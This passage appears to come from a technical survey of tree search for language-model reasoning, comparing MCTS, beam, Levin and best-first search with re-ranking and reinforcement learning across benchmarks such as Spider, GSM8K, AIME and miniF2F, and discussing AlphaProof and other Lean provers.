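Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured the threshold directly in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* They used CodeLlama-13B to write database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. To control the scoring accuracy, they built artificial scorers that had access to the correct result but reported an inverted score some of the time.

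With accuracy at 80% or lower, tree search did worse than re-ranking five complete programs. At 90%, its results improved sharply and it did better than re-ranking.

The scorers available at the time fell short. Chen and colleagues showed language models one right and one wrong program and counted how often they gave the right one the higher score. CodeLlama-13B did so 58% of the time on Spider and 49% on Bird, roughly what random guessing would achieve. Running the programs and showing the scorer the output raised these rates to 84% and 80%. The table compares the two methods, first with the best scorer for each task in the full test and then with a perfect scorer.

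| Task | Re-ranking, real scorer | Tree search, real scorer | Re-ranking, perfect scorer | Tree search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 70.3% | 67.5% | 71.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | 23.7% | 21.7% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | 47.6% | 51.0% | 64.1% | 73.0% |

Tree search was also 10 to 20 times slower. The GSM8K figures for tree search come from only 100 problems, and the difference is within the noise. With a perfect scorer, tree search's gain over re-ranking was statistically significant only on Spider. In at least half of the cases that re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong, the scorer had given a wrong program a higher score than a right one. Once a bad partial program had a high score, the search rarely explored others.

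Chen and colleagues found one scorer above 90%, GPT-4-Turbo, which reached 94% on the mathematics problems. They left it out of the full test because it cost too much.

### Eleven times the text and no gain

By 2025, there were models built to score the steps of a solution. Cinquin and colleagues paired one of these, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen family, with a Qwen language model of the same size and tested them on 23 sets of mathematics problems. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that this reward model beat other process reward models of its size at picking the best of eight answers.

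| Method | Average accuracy | Text generated (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of eight answers | 72.7% | 82 |
| Greedy search, six options per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, adaptive number of options | 70.5% | 90 |
| Beam search (keeps the four best partial solutions) | 71.9% | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

No tree search beat best-of-eight. MCTS matched it statistically but generated eleven times as much text. The closest comparison at equal compute is with the adaptive search, which keeps sampling options for a step until another sample no longer seems worth the compute. It generated about 10% more text than best-of-eight and did significantly worse.

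MCTS scored only 31.7% on one of the 23 sets, where best-of-eight scored 74.0%. On the other 22 it averaged 73.0% against 72.6%. MCTS led by ten points on each of the two sets from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students. That lead is only three problems out of 30 per set, so it is suggestive at most, but it fits the idea that tree search helps on problems where single attempts usually fail.

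The scorer was the obstacle, not the language model. For 79.8% of problems, at least one of the model's eight answers was right, but the scorer chose a right answer for seven percentage points fewer. Its scores were even less reliable for unfinished solutions. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on kinds of problem that the scorer hadn't trained on. The MCTS version probably did better than best-first search because it had the language model finish each solution and used only the scores of finished solutions. Best-first search relies on the score of every partial solution, and it reached a final answer for only about half of the problems.

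Here, search with a good policy but a poor value function wasn't worthwhile. The study covers only one pair of models, but Cinquin and colleagues expect the same result with any scorer that has the same faults.

Tree search does better when partial solutions are easy to judge. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* cites a result that tree search needed nearly four times less compute than independent attempts on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. After each move only the remaining numbers matter, so a partial solution is a smaller puzzle of the same kind.

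### DeepSeek's failed attempt

The obvious remedy for a weak value function is the AlphaZero loop. The AI company DeepSeek tried this while developing its reasoning model R1, but it didn't work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the attempt in an appendix.

1. The researchers prompted the language model to divide its answers into marked steps.
2. MCTS, guided by a value model they had trained beforehand, searched for answers to a collection of questions.
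3. The questions and the answers it found became training data for both the language model and the value model, and the process repeated.

The researchers ran into two problems as they scaled up the search. First, the space of possible texts is exponentially larger than the space of chess moves, so they limited how many continuations each node could have, and the search got stuck on mediocre continuations. Second, the value model influences every step of the search, and they found it very hard to train one that judged small steps well. Without a better value model, further rounds of search did not improve.

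They also objected to using process reward models in training because it's hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. A language model trained against a learned scorer also learns to produce text that scores well without being right, which is a form of the overestimation problem from robot control.

According to the appendix, the failures at DeepSeek don't prove that these approaches can't work, and MCTS can improve answers at test time if a trained value model is available.

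R1 succeeded with reinforcement learning that mostly rewarded checkable final answers, without tree search. The language model learned to write long chains of reasoning in which it checks its work, abandons one approach and tries another. It solved 61.8% of 366 problems from 2024 competitions, using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem and more than twice that on the hardest ones. This is still a search in a loose sense, but the policy itself decides when to backtrack, and it needs no separate value function.

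Taking the most common of many sampled answers also raised R1's score on the 2024 AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%. The same method with 64 answers raised the score of GPT-4o, a model without such training, from 9.3% to 13.4%. The gain from extra samples depends on what the policy can already do, and GPT-4o could solve few of these problems.

### Letting the language model guide itself

A search can leave out the scorer if it is weak. Levin tree search needs only a policy, and *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* uses the probabilities the language model gives to the steps it writes as its policy. The search samples up to three next steps at a time, expands the partial solution with the lowest ratio of depth to probability, and stops at the first finished answer.

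The paper compares it with a depth-first search that follows the best-scored new step and backtracks only when it gets stuck. On most tasks, the depth-first search also calls the language model to judge each step, and those calls count toward the budget. The budget was always large enough for the depth-first search to finish.

| Task | Size of language model | Levin tree search | Depth-first search |
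|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) | 3 billion | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) | 8 billion | 70.4% | 49.0% |
| Stacking blocks, 2 moves | 1 billion | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Stacking blocks, 2 moves | 8 billion | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Stacking blocks, 12 moves | 8 billion | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Sorting five numbers | 8 billion | 47.0% | 47.0% |

According to the paper, Levin tree search does better because it abandons a branch once its probability has fallen far enough, while depth-first search commits to its first choice. The gain depends on the policy. With the smallest language model, the two methods tied on the block tasks, and with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap on the logic puzzles was 21 points.

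The guarantee is weaker here because it covers only solutions among the sampled steps. It is also very loose for text. If every token on the solution path has probability 0.9, a path of ten 20-token steps has a probability of $7 \times 10^{-10}$, and the upper limit is 14 billion expansions. The actual searches generated tens of steps. The formula does not account for the many acceptable wordings of the same argument, which make a solution easier to find.

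Search guided only by the policy beat search that also used a weak scorer. But the paper has no comparison with best-of-n, so it doesn't show that a tree was worth building.

### Searching only during training

During training the correct answers are known, so a search can check its finished answers against them instead of relying on a learned scorer. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was no longer improving much with reinforcement learning. It used MCTS only on problems the model nearly always failed.

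1. The program picks the most promising unexpanded node anywhere in the tree, judging by how well its parent has done and how deep it lies.
2. The language model writes several continuations of up to 256 tokens each and carries on until it reaches final answers.
3. A verifier checks them. A right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the program passes the result back along the path, with more credit for the later steps.
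4. If no answer is right, the program trains on the wrong answer that the language model wrote with the most confidence, so that this mistake becomes less likely.

| Further training | GPU hours | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| More ordinary reinforcement learning | 326 | 61.78% |
| Much more ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch | 330 | 62.95% |

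At equal compute, the language model gained 1.25 points with search and 0.08 without it. The 1.25-point gain is small in absolute terms, but the model had almost stopped improving. After training, it answers without search.

The results depended on how the search was designed. A plain version of MCTS training scored 60.27%, worse than no further training. On 1,200 extremely hard problems, the standard UCT rule ended with an average reward of −0.82, meaning it found a right answer about 9% of the time. Choosing nodes from the whole tree doubled this to about 18%, with slightly fewer iterations.

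Wu and colleagues had a strong policy and an exact value for every finished answer, so they didn't have to train a network to judge half-finished text, the difficulty that stopped DeepSeek. This approach can't help on a new problem whose answer nobody knows.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proofs can be checked exactly, even for new problems. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs, and a small trusted program checks every proof. The user builds a proof with *tactics*, commands that transform the list of goals still to prove. A tactic for induction, for example, replaces one goal with two, the base case and the inductive step. In a search for a proof, the state is the list of remaining goals, each action is a tactic, and Lean is an exact simulator.

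Lean also rejects logically invalid tactics, which immediately removes many bad branches. But it doesn't measure whether a valid tactic brings the proof closer to completion. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, found that 18% of the valid tactics in one run of their prover only led back to a goal already on the same path. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual training reward as only a success signal for a completed proof, so until the proof is complete, the prover has to rely on what it has learned to guide the search.

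### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, applies tree search to formal proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes its 3-billion-parameter network, which takes the current goals as input, proposes tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. When a tactic leaves several goals, the estimate counts only the longest branch, and the state's value is the negative of that count. For example, if one goal needs three more tactics and the other needs seven, the value is −7.

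The search uses the same pUCT rule as MuZero, with three changes.

- An untried tactic can be any text, so the search samples a handful at each node and samples more as visits accumulate.
- Where several goals remain, all of them need proofs, so the search works first on the one that looks hardest. If that one is impossible, effort on the easy ones is wasted.
- It never commits to a move. A proof attempt has no opponent and no clock, so one tree can grow until it contains a proof or the budget runs out.

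Before any reinforcement learning, AlphaProof's network was trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Its first searches are therefore far from random, which solves the starting problem of the twenty-press lock. The researchers then used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these, favouring problems it solved only some of the time. The researchers trained the network on the proofs it found and discarded the failures.

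Hubert and colleagues ran the same search with copies of the network saved at different stages of training. The final copy solved about 30% of historical problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 simulations. Earlier copies never reached that rate, even with vastly more search. The simulator was exact and the search rule was the same throughout, so the difference comes from the network.

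The next table shows how extra compute affects results when the network stays the same. The IMO column covers past non-geometry problems, and the Putnam column covers a held-out set from an undergraduate competition. A TPU is Google's AI chip.

| Compute per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Retraining on the problem, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
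| Retraining on the problem, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times longer added 10.5 and 11.5 points, or a little over one point per doubling. For the last two rows, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof trained on those before trying the original again. Most of that compute therefore went into improving the network that guides the search. From 12 TPU hours to 500 TPU days, the gain per doubling was about 1.5 points on the IMO problems and 1.7 on the Putnam problems. This is only modestly better than plain search, even on the generous assumption that plain search would have kept up its earlier rate.

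At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of this retraining on each. It didn't solve either of the two combinatorics problems. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, it scored at the silver-medal level.

AlphaProof had a strong policy, a trained value function and an exact simulator, and search helped. Hubert and colleagues don't report a version with only the policy or only the value function. BFS-Prover, a 2025 system built on a large pretrained language model, searches without a learned value function. According to Kripner and Straka, its developers argue that simple best-first search can do better than MCTS in this setting.

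### Provers that write the whole proof

Other systems do not use tree search. A language model reads the statement and writes an entire Lean proof, often after long informal reasoning, and Lean checks it. If the proof fails, the language model tries again. The language model must itself work out what the goals are after every tactic, so it serves as both the policy and the model of the environment.

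The table lists published scores on the test half of miniF2F, a collection of mostly high-school competition problems.

| Prover | Tree search over tactics | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertree Proof Search (2022) | yes | 41.0% |
| NanoProof (2026) | yes | 50.8% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters (2025) | yes | 86.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) | no | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | no | 88.9% |
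| AlphaProof, 2 TPU minutes (2025) | yes | 96.3% |
| Seed-Prover (2025) | no | 99.6% |

The scores come from different versions of the benchmark and very different budgets, so small gaps are not meaningful. Still, provers with and without tree search appear at both the top and the bottom of the upper half of the scores, and the strong ones all have a large, well-trained policy. NanoProof's search closely follows AlphaProof's, and Kripner and Straka tested it on the same version of the benchmark. But they trained a small network from scratch with more than ten thousand times less compute than AlphaProof used, and NanoProof solves about half as many problems.

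NanoProof also shows how a policy that proposes too few distinct moves limits a search. At 32% of nodes, the network proposed the same tactic more than once, which left fewer branches to explore. Forcing the proposals to start differently raised the score by two points with 16 simulations.

For a while, tree search looked better on harder problems. AlphaProof, which uses tree search, solved 27.9% of a set of Putnam problems in two TPU minutes, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3% of the same set. Later systems closed this gap. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned to call tools while it reasons, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition. Two other agent systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12.

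Top systems still use search. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO by combining guided search in Lean with a language model that drafts lemmas informally and then formalises them. Lemmas help the search in the same way that milestones help rerooted Levin tree search. Similarly, BFS-Prover-V2's score on miniF2F rose from 86.1% to 95.1% when it used the general-purpose language model Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner.

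This evidence doesn't settle how search compares with a bigger policy at equal compute, which Kripner and Straka call an open question. Pretraining the language model that BFS-Prover-V2 is built on took about a thousand times more compute than NanoProof's whole pipeline, and reported budgets leave out that pretraining. Neither AlphaProof nor the earlier provers most like it came with public training data or code that others could run, so outside researchers had no such system to test until NanoProof.
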